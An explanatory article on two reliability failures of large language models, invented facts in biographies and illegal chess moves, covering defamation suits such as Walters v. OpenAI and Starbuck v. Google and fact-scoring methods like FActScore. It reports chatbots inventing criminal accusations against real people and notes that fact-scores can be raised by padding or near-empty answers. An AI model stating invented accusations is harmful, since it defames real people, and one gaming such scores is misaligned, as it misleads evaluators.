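# Invented facts in biographies and illegal moves in chess: two reliability failures of large language models

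## The two tasks and why they are compared

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is wrong. A biography may include a false birthplace, a degree the person never earned or a book they never wrote. A chess move may look normal but be illegal in that position. How often these errors occur depends heavily on the model, how recent it is and how it is tested.

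### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, but an unusual surname may take several. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred such rounds.

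When a language model completes the sentence "The actor was born in", it assigns high probabilities to city names because they often follow such words in its training text. If the actor is famous and the training data included many pages about him, the right city may well have the highest probability. If the data included little about him, the probability is likely to be spread over several plausible cities, but the model still outputs one of them, and the sentence reads as well as it would for the famous actor.

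No part of a round checks a city against a birth register or a chess move against the rules. What the model learned in training shapes the probabilities, perhaps very strongly, but the model produces a false city in the same way as a true one. Any checking is done by other software. The specialised chess model in *CHSM8* (2026) scores only the legal moves listed by a separate chess library, so it cannot make an illegal move. Its developers also tried blocking illegal options during training, and found that the model then never learned to suppress them itself, though they ran each variant only once. *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test for general-purpose models, lets the model attempt illegal moves. The model may ask to see the board, ask for the list of legal moves or simply make a move, and the game software returns an error message if the move is illegal.

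Because a language model chooses tokens with some randomness, it can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but the model answered 2 on some tries and 3 on others.

Kalai and colleagues caution against blaming word-by-word writing for all of these errors, since human speakers also produce one word at a time. Their mathematical analysis covers any model that developers fit to the overall distribution of language, and errors arise even in models that don't predict next words. The missing check therefore explains why a false statement reaches the reader, but not why the statement had a high probability.

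### Base, chat and reasoning models

Developers train a model in stages, and it matters which stage a test used.

The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to a huge body of text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question about where someone was born, the model may continue with an answer or with more quiz questions, because its training text contains both patterns. If the text is a record of a chess game that stops after ten moves, the model will probably add an eleventh.

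In post-training, developers train the base model further, typically on example conversations and ratings of its answers, until it responds to requests. The result is a chat model, the kind most people have used. Kalai and colleagues note that reducing invented facts is often one goal of post-training, and cite several techniques that have lowered the rate.

A reasoning model has had further training to write out its working before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early and prominent example. The distinction between chat and reasoning models has since become less clear, because some models let the user choose how much working they do. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports separate results for GPT-5 at minimal and moderate reasoning settings, so the name "GPT-5" alone would not identify what the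 researchers tested.

Written reasoning can help more with chess moves than with birthdays. In chess, it can include reconstructing the board square by square and testing whether a proposed move breaks a rule, since the rules and the game so far are both available. If a birthday left no usable trace in the model, no amount of reasoning will derive it, and the best outcome is a statement that the model cannot supply the date, or a web search if the model has that tool. The reasoning is also generated token by token, with no more of a check than the answer gets.

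### The chess needed

A chessboard has eight columns, called files and lettered a to h, and eight rows, called ranks and numbered 1 to 8. Each square takes its name from its file and rank, so e4 is on the e-file and the fourth rank. White's pieces start on ranks 1 and 2, Black's on ranks 7 and 8. White moves first and the players alternate. A ply is one move by one player. Chess players often use "move" for a pair of plies, one by each side, so a game of 20 moves has 40 plies.

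Bishops move along diagonals, rooks along files and ranks, and the queen along all three. None of them may pass over another piece. Only the knight can jump over other pieces, and it lands two squares away in one direction and one to the side. The king moves one square. Pawns move straight ahead, one square or two on their first move, and capture diagonally forward.

A king under attack is in check. Under the Laws of Chess that the international chess federation (FIDE, 2022) has applied since January 2023, players may not make a move that puts or leaves their own king in check. A piece is therefore pinned when it alone stands between its own king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen. It may not leave the line of attack, even for a square it could normally move to.

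Castling is the only move that shifts two pieces of the same side at once. The king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king has just crossed. FIDE rules allow it only if neither piece has moved before, no piece stands between them, and no enemy piece attacks the square the king leaves, crosses or reaches. A player therefore needs to know whether the king or rook has moved earlier in the game, as well as where the pieces are now.

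There are two common ways of giving a position in text. The first is a move list, the record of every move from the start:

`1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. O-O`

Each entry names a piece by its capital letter (N for knight, since K means king) and the square where it arrives. Pawns have no letter, and O-O stands for castling on the king's side. After these seven plies it is Black's turn. The second way is FEN, short for Forsyth–Edwards Notation, a one-line code for the position itself. The same position in FEN is:

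`r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQ1RK1 b kq - 1 4`

The eight groups between slashes describe the ranks from the eighth down to the first. Capital letters are White's pieces, lowercase letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares. For example, the group "2np4" describes the sixth rank: two empty squares, a black knight on c6, a black pawn on d6, and four empty squares. The "b" after the ranks means that Black is to move. The "kq" gives the remaining castling rights. Black may still castle on either side once the way is clear, while White has already castled. The dash means that no pawn has just advanced two squares. The last two numbers are the number of plies since the last pawn move or capture and the number of the current move.

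In this position, Black's knight on c6 is pinned because it is the only piece on the diagonal between White's bishop on b5 and Black's king on e8. The knight could otherwise move to five squares, including d4, but the pin makes all five moves illegal. On Black's previous turn, the pawn was still on d7, shielding the king, so the same move, written "Nd4" in both cases, was legal.

The FEN gives the location of every piece, though a player still has to see the diagonal across four separate groups of characters. With the move list, the player must first work out the position by following every move, and one mistake can make every later position wrong. The list can also be long. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes a checkmate exercise that gives the moves of a game up to White's 37th, 73 plies in all, and asks for a move that ends the game at once. According to its description, the exercise tests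 the ability to keep track of the board, among other abilities, and a piece moved on move 3 might move again on move 20.

Early in a game, much of this work is unnecessary. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's June 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* gives the example of the Ruy Lopez, the opening that begins with the first five plies above. Thousands of web pages contain that sequence, so a program can choose the next move solely by how often it follows in text, without tracking where the pieces are. Only 20 positions are possible after White's first ply, but by the middle of the game there are billions, and few of them will have appeared in any training text.

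### Why the tasks go together, and where they part

The same essay is the main reason for comparing chess with biography. In it, Marcus attributes a chatbot's claim that the American actor Harry Shearer is British and a chatbot's illegal queen move over a knight to one defect, the lack of a stable internal model of the world. In *Not on the Best Path*, a conversation with Leah Hoffmann, he also said that such systems do not do formal reasoning in chess or basic fact-checking. Researchers dispute his diagnosis. The comparison is useful even if he is wrong about the cause, because the tasks share several features that make their errors worth studying together.

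In both tasks, the wrong output looks like the work of someone competent. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three supplied a title and a year, and all three got both wrong. DeepSeek's answer began "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed the degree at Harvard in 2005. A reader couldn't tell from the wording that this was false, or from the notation "Nd4" that a move was illegal. But a reader can check the dissertation in a library catalogue and the move with a chess program, whereas two readers could argue at length over whether an essay is any good.

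The errors are also puzzling because the training data seems to have contained the correct information. Marcus points to the rules of chess on Wikipedia and many other sites, the millions of recorded games that training probably includes, and the thousands of pages about Shearer. The models can clearly recite the rules. Marcus told the former world champion Garry Kasparov that they do so because the texts they learned from contain them, according to The Decoder's *Gary Marcus calls the belief in LLM understanding*. His account of the training data is a reasonable inference, but for biography it holds only for people about whom much has been written. It also does not apply to every chess model. The specialised models described in *Mixture of Masters* (2026) learn from game records and have to infer what is legal from statistical patterns.

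The differences between the tasks matter at least as much as the similarities. Chess has a complete set of rules for how pieces may move. Under FIDE's Laws of Chess, a move is legal if it meets the requirements for moving the pieces and illegal otherwise. FIDE acknowledges in the preface that the Laws cannot cover every situation that may arise during a game, but this definition covers every move. A short program can therefore check whether any move is legal in any position. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* uses python-chess, a free software library, for this check. Researchers can also generate as many new positions as they like, including ones that no training text contains, and check moves in them with the same certainty.

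Facts about people follow no such rules. A person's name and profession don't determine her birth date. Records are also uneven, with many pages on a film star and perhaps a single line on a local official. Two reference works may give different birth years, and a claim that appears in neither may still be true. Anyone scoring a biography has to choose a source first, and the score depends partly on that choice.

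Kalai and colleagues distinguish errors that arise because a model fits a real pattern badly, as when someone uses a straight line as the boundary of a circular region, from errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where there is no pattern to fit. Legal moves seem to belong with the patterns, since a model that had learned the rules and tracked the board correctly could get every case right, even in positions it had never seen. But a model that had learned everything learnable about birthdays in general would still not know the birthday of a person missing from its data.

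When a model lacks information about an obscure person, "I don't know" may be the best answer, and a fair test of biography has to decide how to score it. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because a model always has at least one legal move on its turn. Under FIDE rules, a player with no legal move has been checkmated or stalemated, and the game is over.

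## What counts as an invented fact about a person

An invented fact is a specific claim that a text states as true although it is false or has no source. A claim is specific if somebody could check it, such as a birthplace, a job title or a conviction. "Widely admired" is too vague to count. Fiction that the user asked for and guesses presented as guesses do not count either. One sentence can contain both true and invented claims, so FActScore, a method for scoring machine-written biographies, checks each claim separately.

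In early May 2025, a friend sent Harry Shearer a biography of him that closely mixed true and false claims. It came from Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with Google's search results. Marcus went through it in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* after meeting Shearer. The summary was right that Shearer voices many characters in *The Simpsons* and played the bass player in the film *This Is Spinal Tap*. But it called him British, though he was born and raised in Los Angeles, named the bass player David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls, and connected Shearer with *Jaws*, a film he says he had nothing to do with. Marcus does not give the search that produced the summary. *Harry Shearer*, a machine-written biography in the research encyclopedia LLMpedia, has the birthplace right, so not every language model makes this mistake.

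Of the three errors, only "David Stanhill" looks entirely invented, since neither Marcus nor Shearer knows of anyone by that name. The *Jaws* credit may have had a source, because Marcus writes "whatever X may allege", possibly meaning that the same claim appears in posts on the social network X.

Marcus lists the summary's omissions separately. The summary did not mention that Shearer co-wrote *This Is Spinal Tap* or that he wrote for and performed on *Saturday Night Live*. These gaps make it a poor biography, but an omission is not an invented fact because it makes no claim that could be false.

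### Where a false claim comes from

A checker can usually establish that a claim is false, but finding out how the model arrived at it is much harder because the sentence doesn't show its origin. The definition therefore covers false claims of every origin. The origin still matters for preventing errors. For example, a web search can correct an outdated job title, but it can also bring up pages about a different person with the same name.

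The table uses a fictional chemist, Anna Lind, to separate errors that people often lump together as hallucinations.

| Error | Claim in the biography | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pure invention | She won the Halden Medal in 1998 | There is no such medal |
| Outdated fact | She heads a laboratory in Oslo | She left it in 2022 |
| Merger of two people | She played handball for Norway | Another Anna Lind did |
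| Misattributed deed | She faked data in a 2009 paper | A colleague faked the data, and she reported him |
| Copied error | She was born in 1961 | She was born in 1960, but a newspaper misprinted the year |
| Overstated source | A court found her negligent | Someone sued her for negligence, and the case ended without a finding |

Only the medal is "invented" in the everyday sense. In the other rows, the model had something to work from, even if it used it wrongly. A test that checks the biography against a reference work will usually mark all six as errors, but it would pass the birth year if it used the newspaper instead.

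Some of these errors have led to lawsuits. In July 2023 Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. A Bing search that used ChatGPT had produced a statement that he pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States and was sentenced to eighteen years in prison. The search had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist whose first name differs only in the order of two letters, so a careless checker could look up the wrong man and find every detail confirmed. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration and paused the case, so it has not ruled on the claim.

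Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had been the whistleblower in a bribery affair. ChatGPT generated the false claim that he had gone to prison over it. Reports of the affair would have placed his name close to words such as "bribery" and "prison", so getting his role wrong could produce the claim. Hood began legal action against OpenAI in 2023, and the matter ended in early 2024 after corrections to ChatGPT's outputs, according to *Who is to blame when AI defames?* (Milo and Wheeler, 2026).

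*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes two suits by Sergii Grybniak that involve a subtler distortion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A federal court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations open, and he then settled without admitting them. Grybniak says that AI outputs from Google and X stated that a federal court had held him responsible for securities fraud. The accusation, the case and the $100,000 penalty he paid were real, but if his account is right, the finding of fraud was false. Volokh points out that libel suits against newspapers are commonly based on this kind of exaggeration.

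### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a model has no information about a local official's birthday and writes "3 March". If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the date will be right for about one official in 365. When the date is right, the birth register supports the claim, so it is not an invented fact, even though the model guessed it.

That result is sensible as a judgment of whether a reader can rely on the text, but misleading about whether the model has the information. One way to check the latter is to ask several times, since a guess may change between answers, as DeepSeek-V3's letter counts did when Kalai and colleagues tested it. But consistent answers don't prove that the model has the information. When a writer for the British magazine Prospect repeatedly asked ChatGPT for his own biography, certain errors kept recurring.

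A claim can also be true but have no source. A biography might name the street where the official grew up even though no document records it. The definition counts this claim as invented even if the official later confirms it, because the model had no record to learn from and nobody could have checked the claim when the model made it.

The definition has to be more lenient where sources disagree. If one encyclopedia gives a birth year of 1948 and another gives 1949, neither year is invented, though a careful biography would mention both. A third year that appears in no source is invented. A false statement about what a source contains also counts as invented, even when sources disagree. People may still dispute whether Grybniak committed fraud, but anyone can check whether the court's ruling found that he did.

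The claim "Two colleagues accused her of theft" is true if they did accuse her, even if she stole nothing. To disprove it, she would have to show that nobody ever made the accusation, and no document can prove that. The best evidence is a thorough search that finds no trace of it. This is the main reason the definition includes claims with no source as well as claims that a source contradicts.

Sometimes the user's request contributes to the error. Freethink's *AI skeptic Gary Marcus on AI’s moral and technical shortcomings* reports that Tim Spalding asked ChatGPT to write Marcus's biography and mention his pet, and that the result included a pet chicken called Henrietta. Marcus, who received the text from a reader in 2023, has no chicken and no pet of that name. The request assumed that he had a pet, and a better answer would have questioned that. Henrietta is still an invented fact, because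 the model made up the chicken and its name and presented them as true. However, this example is weaker evidence than the Shearer biography of what happens when someone asks an ordinary question.

The model may not have entirely invented Henrietta. Marcus notes that another Gary, Gary Oswalt, illustrated a book with "Henrietta" in its title, and suggests that the model may have combined the two men. Nobody can confirm this without access to the model's training data and internal workings.

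### Walters v. OpenAI

Most published cases show a striking output but not what led to it. The court papers in *Walters v. OpenAI* are more informative because they include the user's prompts.

On 3 May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington State. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), the version he used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection and limited knowledge of events after 2021. Riehl first pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation, pasted only a link to the complaint and asked for a bulleted list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or retrieve documents.

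After further requests, the ABA Journal reports, it produced a false account in which the foundation was suing Mark Walters, a radio host, for defrauding it and embezzling its funds. Walters was a spokesperson for the foundation, but he had no part in the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

ChatGPT summarised the complaint correctly when it had the text, but invented a different case when it had only the address. This contrast is useful, although OpenAI wrote the memorandum to defend itself and two conversations are not a controlled experiment. OpenAI also says that Riehl and Walters later tried to recreate the error, and that there is no evidence that ChatGPT ever repeated it. An invented fact can therefore be hard to reproduce, unlike the recurring errors in the *Prospect* writer's biography.

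Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on three separate grounds. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes from her order.

Her first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Riehl did not believe it, and a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact without checking, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fictional answers.

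The second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault. He offered no evidence that it took less care than a reasonable publisher would, arguing instead that releasing a chatbot known to make such errors was negligent in itself. Cason rejected this argument because it would make the company liable for every error, however much care it took. She also found that Walters had not proved "actual malice", as American law required him to do because he was a public figure. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

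Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He had conceded that he suffered no actual harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

None of these grounds implies that the accusation was true, and OpenAI itself called it a mistake. Walters lost the lawsuit, but his case is still a clear example of an invented fact. Its value as a legal precedent is less certain. Haynes Boone notes that the ruling is one trial court's view of unusual facts, and asks what would happen if many people received an output or if the recipient believed it. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, such suits have little point.

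### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

The American activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025. He said he had discovered in August 2024 that its chatbot, Meta AI, was producing false statements about him, including that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to Milo and Wheeler, his information eventually disappeared from the chatbot's text outputs, but its voice feature then produced a new claim that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct. The parties settled in August 2025 without a court ruling on the chatbot's statements, and Joel Kaplan of Meta apologised publicly.

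In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists 22 outputs from his complaint, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include claims that he was convicted of violating a restraining order, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Bloomberg Law reports that Starbuck also alleges that when he asked Google's systems to verify a statement, they made up news articles and attributed them to real journalists.

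No court has yet tested these allegations, but Google does not contend that the outputs are true. Adams's list gives a date for each output but no prompt, and she uses "Google AI" for several products, so readers cannot tell from her opinion which model produced which statement.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused Google's request to dismiss the case. Her decision is consistent with the one in Georgia, which Cason made after both sides had gathered evidence. On a motion to dismiss, a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Google relied on its disclaimers, but Adams had no evidence of what they said or who had seen them. She added that Delaware law does not require a recipient to have believed the statement. Starbuck also alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department before any of the 22 outputs appeared, while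 Walters had not told OpenAI of the error before suing.

Press coverage of the ruling contains an error that a model could easily repeat, and the model's false statement would then have a source. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Adams had allowed claims about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, to go forward, including one that it had linked Starbuck to a white supremacist. But her opinion treats the 2023 Bard statements as background, and they are not among the statements Starbuck is suing over.

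Starbuck bases two of his allegations on text that he says Google's AI produced about itself. According to this text, the AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and there was a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck cannot call the system unreliable and also rely on what it produced about itself. Adams let both allegations stand because they were possible and she could not draw inferences against Starbuck so early in the case.

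The model's statements are weak evidence about the system. The model had no basis for the number of users unless the surrounding software had given it access to usage records, and the confession may itself be an invented fact.

The Capitol riot appears in four of the 22 outputs, a year after Starbuck first found the claim in Meta's chatbot. By August 2025, news outlets had been covering his suit against Meta for months, and an Associated Press report by Parvini (2025) had mentioned both Starbuck and the riot. Google's systems may have distorted such reports rather than invented the claim independently, though no published evidence settles the question. The case shows how an invented claim can acquire sources once people write about it, even to deny it.

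### How cases come to light

By Volokh's count, Grybniak's lawsuits were the eighth and ninth of this kind in American courts as of June 2026. Such lawsuits are very few compared with the answers chatbots give, but they don't measure how rare invented facts are, because someone must notice the false claim, find it damaging enough to act on, and have the money and persistence to sue. A false claim about a prison sentence might lead to a lawsuit, but an invented prize or a wrong birthplace almost never will. The two milder errors described here became known because they concerned Marcus and someone he knew.

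The same process favours people who are already well known. Walters and Starbuck both have large audiences, and journalists ask about them. A model may invent more facts per biography about a local official, but few people will ask about her and fewer will check. The cases also leave out correct biographies, because nobody reports those. Several cases involve systems from 2023 that their makers have since replaced.

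The cases show that chatbots have invented serious accusations against real people, but not how often this happens. To estimate the rate, researchers have to choose the people before seeing any output and then check the ordinary claims as well as the alarming ones.

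## Scoring a biography fact by fact

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) meets both conditions. It fixed a list of people in advance, asked each language model for a biography of everyone on it, and checked every claim in the answers, however dull. A model's score is its factual precision, the share of its claims that a chosen source supports. Later methods mostly keep this procedure and change one part, such as the source or the kinds of claim that count.

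### From a name to a score

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia articles from Wikidata, a public database. To cover both celebrities and obscure people, they sorted candidates into five levels of fame and four world regions, then drew evenly from the resulting 20 groups. They measured fame by the number of times Wikipedia mentions the person or the number of views the person's article gets, whichever is larger. A person counts as "very rare" if that number is below 100 and "very frequent" if it is 100,000 or more. Obscure people probably make up a larger share of this list than of ordinary users' questions, so the average score applies to this mix of people, not to typical use.

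Each model received the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. The researchers removed responses in which the model declined to answer and split the rest into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A sentence about an actor's debut in a 1992 film, for example, yields separate facts about the debut, the film and the year. Sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. *OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version of the method, notes that with smaller units, checkers don't need the subjective label "partly supported".

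InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, first split the biographies into facts, and human annotators then revised its work. They divided its facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Deciding where one fact ends and the next begins is therefore partly a matter of judgment, and it affects the score because the number of facts is the denominator.

Freelance fact-checkers then compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the person. "Not supported" covers both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts that it doesn't mention. Two people independently checked a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the model.

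If a biography y contains n atomic facts and the source supports s of them, the formula is:

`f(y) = s / n`

`FActScore of a model = average of f(y) over the prompts it answered`

Each answered prompt has the same weight, so a biography with 10 facts counts as much as one with 60. The average excludes refusals, so a model that answers only the prompts about film stars could outscore one that attempts the whole list. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the share of prompts answered and the average number of facts alongside the score.

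The score's denominator includes irrelevant facts, as the published figures show. Across all of ChatGPT's prompts, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% were "not supported" and 8.3% were "irrelevant", and the model declined the remaining 14.2%. Its score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the sum of the three labels without the refusals.

The researchers' released software penalizes very short answers, although the formula in their paper does not. According to PyPI's *FActScore* page, the penalty applies to biographies with fewer than about ten facts, or roughly two sentences, and users can switch it off. The code, mirrored on uithub, multiplies f(y) by `exp(1 − 10/n)` when the number of facts, n, is 10 or less. The factor is 1 at ten facts, 0.51 at six and 0.10 at three.

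The same code can detect refusals, but this is off by default. Its general-purpose detector treats an answer as a refusal if it starts with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more". It could miss a refusal such as "I'm not familiar with this person", and the software might then split that refusal into facts and score them.

### A worked example

Suppose that Anna Lind, the fictional chemist from the previous section, has a Wikipedia article, and that a model writes: "Anna Lind (born 1961) is a Norwegian chemist. She studied in Bergen, heads a laboratory in Oslo and won the Halden Medal in 1998."

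| Atomic fact | Her article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1961 | Gives 1960 | Not supported |
| She is Norwegian | Agrees | Supported |
| She is a chemist | Agrees | Supported |
| She studied in Bergen | Agrees | Supported |
| She heads a laboratory in Oslo | She left it in 2022 | Not supported |
| She won the Halden Medal in 1998 | Mentions no medal | Not supported |

The source supports three facts out of six, so f(y) is 50%. With the penalty for short answers, it falls to about 26%.

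Now the writer adds four trivial statements: she is a woman, she is a scientist, she went to university, and she has worked in Norway. All four are true, so the score is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and the penalty no longer applies. Ten more such statements would raise the score to 17 out of 20, or 85%, though the biography would still have the same three errors. If the writer instead deletes the errors and adds nothing, f(y) is 100%, but the penalty reduces the score to about 10%, so the only version without errors scores lowest.

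Padding that isn't about her can lower or raise the score. A human checker would label "Oslo is the capital of Norway" irrelevant, which lowers the original 50% to 3 out of 7, or 43%. The automatic version of FActScore labels facts only true or false, so if it accepts the sentence, the score rises to 4 out of 7, or 57%.

### What the 2023 tests found

When people checked the facts, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine, 71.5%. InstructGPT answered almost every prompt, while ChatGPT answered 86% and PerplexityAI 91%. These results are for systems from early 2023 and are a poor guide to newer models, whose scores are in the next section.

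PerplexityAI's score surprised the researchers, because copying from the right Wikipedia article would have scored 100%. They examined 30 of its unsupported facts. Twenty contradicted Wikipedia or described something that the article would have mentioned if it were true. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been its Pitcher of the Week. The other ten were opinions, checkers' mistakes, an irrelevant remark and a case where Wikipedia was inconsistent. Thirty facts are a small sample, but they show that the score counts some things as errors that are not inventions. Citations did not indicate accuracy either, as PerplexityAI gave one for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported sentences.

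Fame affected the scores much more than the choice of system did. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. PerplexityAI's score halved, even though it could search the web. ChatGPT was therefore fairly dependable on celebrities but mostly wrong about people with little written about them, a difference that its overall score of 58% doesn't show.

In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were also less accurate than facts near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which training texts mention often, and because an early mistake can lead to others that depend on it. Their data don't separate the two explanations. Either way, a test with only short questions would miss the errors that appear only late in a long answer.

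### Handing the checking to software

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers built an automatic scorer. InstructGPT splits the text into individual facts, and a search program finds the five passages in the person's Wikipedia article that best match each fact. A second language model then receives a prompt containing the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". One version adds a test that hides the words of the fact one at a time and measures how likely each hidden word is, given Wikipedia passages. In that version, a fact counts as supported only if it passes both tests.

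The paper's abstract gives an error rate of under 2%, meaning the gap between the scorer's overall figure and the human one, but this holds only if one picks the best version of the scorer for each system. The two-test version with a small LLaMA model as the judge missed the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. With ChatGPT as the judge and no second test, the errors for the same three systems were 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points. Someone scoring a new model has no human labels, so they can't know which version will be closest.

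The overall gap can also be small when many individual verdicts are wrong, because the errors can cancel out. ChatGPT made fewer mistakes on individual facts than the LLaMA version, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, which raised the total. The LLaMA version made mistakes in both directions.

The researchers then ran the scorer on 6,500 biographies of 500 new people. The paper's abstract speaks of 13 recent models, but the set consisted of ten new models, InstructGPT and ChatGPT again, and biographies written by humans. The human texts scored well above every model. They came from DBpedia, however, a database that takes its text from Wikipedia, so the comparison was very favourable to them. The package page on PyPI lists the scores of the 12 models, of which these are seven:

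| Model (2023) | Prompts answered | Facts per biography | Score, ChatGPT as judge | Score, LLaMA version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 61 | 73.1% | 59.9% |
| ChatGPT | 84% | 37 | 71.6% | 60.4% |
| Alpaca 65B | 100% | 17 | 55.6% | 46.3% |
| InstructGPT | 100% | 28 | 52.8% | 41.7% |
| Alpaca 7B | 100% | 17 | 39.7% | 36.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 91% | 46 | 38.9% | 36.9% |
| StableLM 7B | 67% | 38 | 17.3% | 16.3% |

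The two columns of scores have a correlation of 0.99, so the models rank in almost the same order in both. But the columns differ by 13 points on GPT-4, which scores higher than ChatGPT in one and lower in the other, so a FActScore is hard to interpret unless its judge is named.

### Precision against coverage

Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B have nearly the same precision, but Vicuna's biographies contain more than twice as many facts. Multiplying precision by the number of facts gives roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported facts for Alpaca, and 18 supported and 28 unsupported for Vicuna. A reader who wants to learn about the person may prefer Vicuna, while one who can't check anything may prefer Alpaca because it gives fewer unsupported facts.

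A model can earn a high score by writing almost nothing. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with five published methods meant to reduce invented facts. One of them, FAITH, produced the highest precision on biographies, 37% against 35% for the original model, but it shortened the biographies from an average of 274 words to three.

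Leaving refusals out of the average has a similar effect. The same researchers used 500 short factual questions to test a model released by the developers of another method, KnowRL. Its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% even though its correct answers fell from nine to two, because the measure excluded the 93% of questions that the model now declined.

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024, together with a set of prompts called LongFact. SAFE includes coverage in its score. LongFact goes beyond biographies, so a Wikipedia article about one person is no longer enough as a source. SAFE splits the answer into facts, rewrites vague ones so that each makes sense alone ("she" becomes a name), and drops those irrelevant to the prompt. A language model then writes web searches for each remaining fact and judges it by the results, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes.

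The coverage measure needs a number K, the count of supported facts that earns full marks. Amatya and colleagues write it as follows, for an answer with S supported facts out of T:

`precision P = S / T`

`recall R = S / K, but never more than 1`

`F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)`

F1@K is low if either precision or recall is low. With K set at 20, Anna Lind's original biography has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.15, for a score of 0.23. The error-free version with three facts scores 0.26, so deleting mistakes now raises the score slightly. The version padded with four trivial facts scores 0.47, higher than both. Recall depends only on the number of supported facts, so four trivial ones raise it as much as four important ones. F1@K solves the problem of the three-word biography but increases the benefit of padding.

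Scores also depend on the choice of K. VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models make, so adding a model that makes many claims changes every model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that the same biographies by the original Llama model scored 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids this problem by reporting precision alongside the raw number of supported claims. The choice of prompts also affects scores. When Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026, absolute scores for an unchanged model moved by about 19 points.

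VeriScore's main change is to extract only claims that can be verified. FActScore treats every statement in a biography as checkable, but PerplexityAI had copied a critic's praise of an actor's achievements as "heroic", which no source can confirm or refute. VeriScore reads each sentence together with its neighbours, which makes SAFE's rewriting step unnecessary, and checks the claims by web search. It also drops SAFE's relevance test, which Song and colleagues argued threw out many checkable claims. Even so, Amatya and colleagues found that in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore had listed bare song titles as claims and marked them supported.

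### Checking facts one at a time

This approach assumes that a biography is as accurate as its separate facts, which is not true when the facts belong to different people. For example, a biography that merges the chemist Anna Lind with a handball player of the same name can have a source for every fact and still not describe any real person. D-FActScore, a variant of FActScore, is meant to handle this case by taking into account which person each fact is about, so that true facts about two people don't count as an accurate biography of one.

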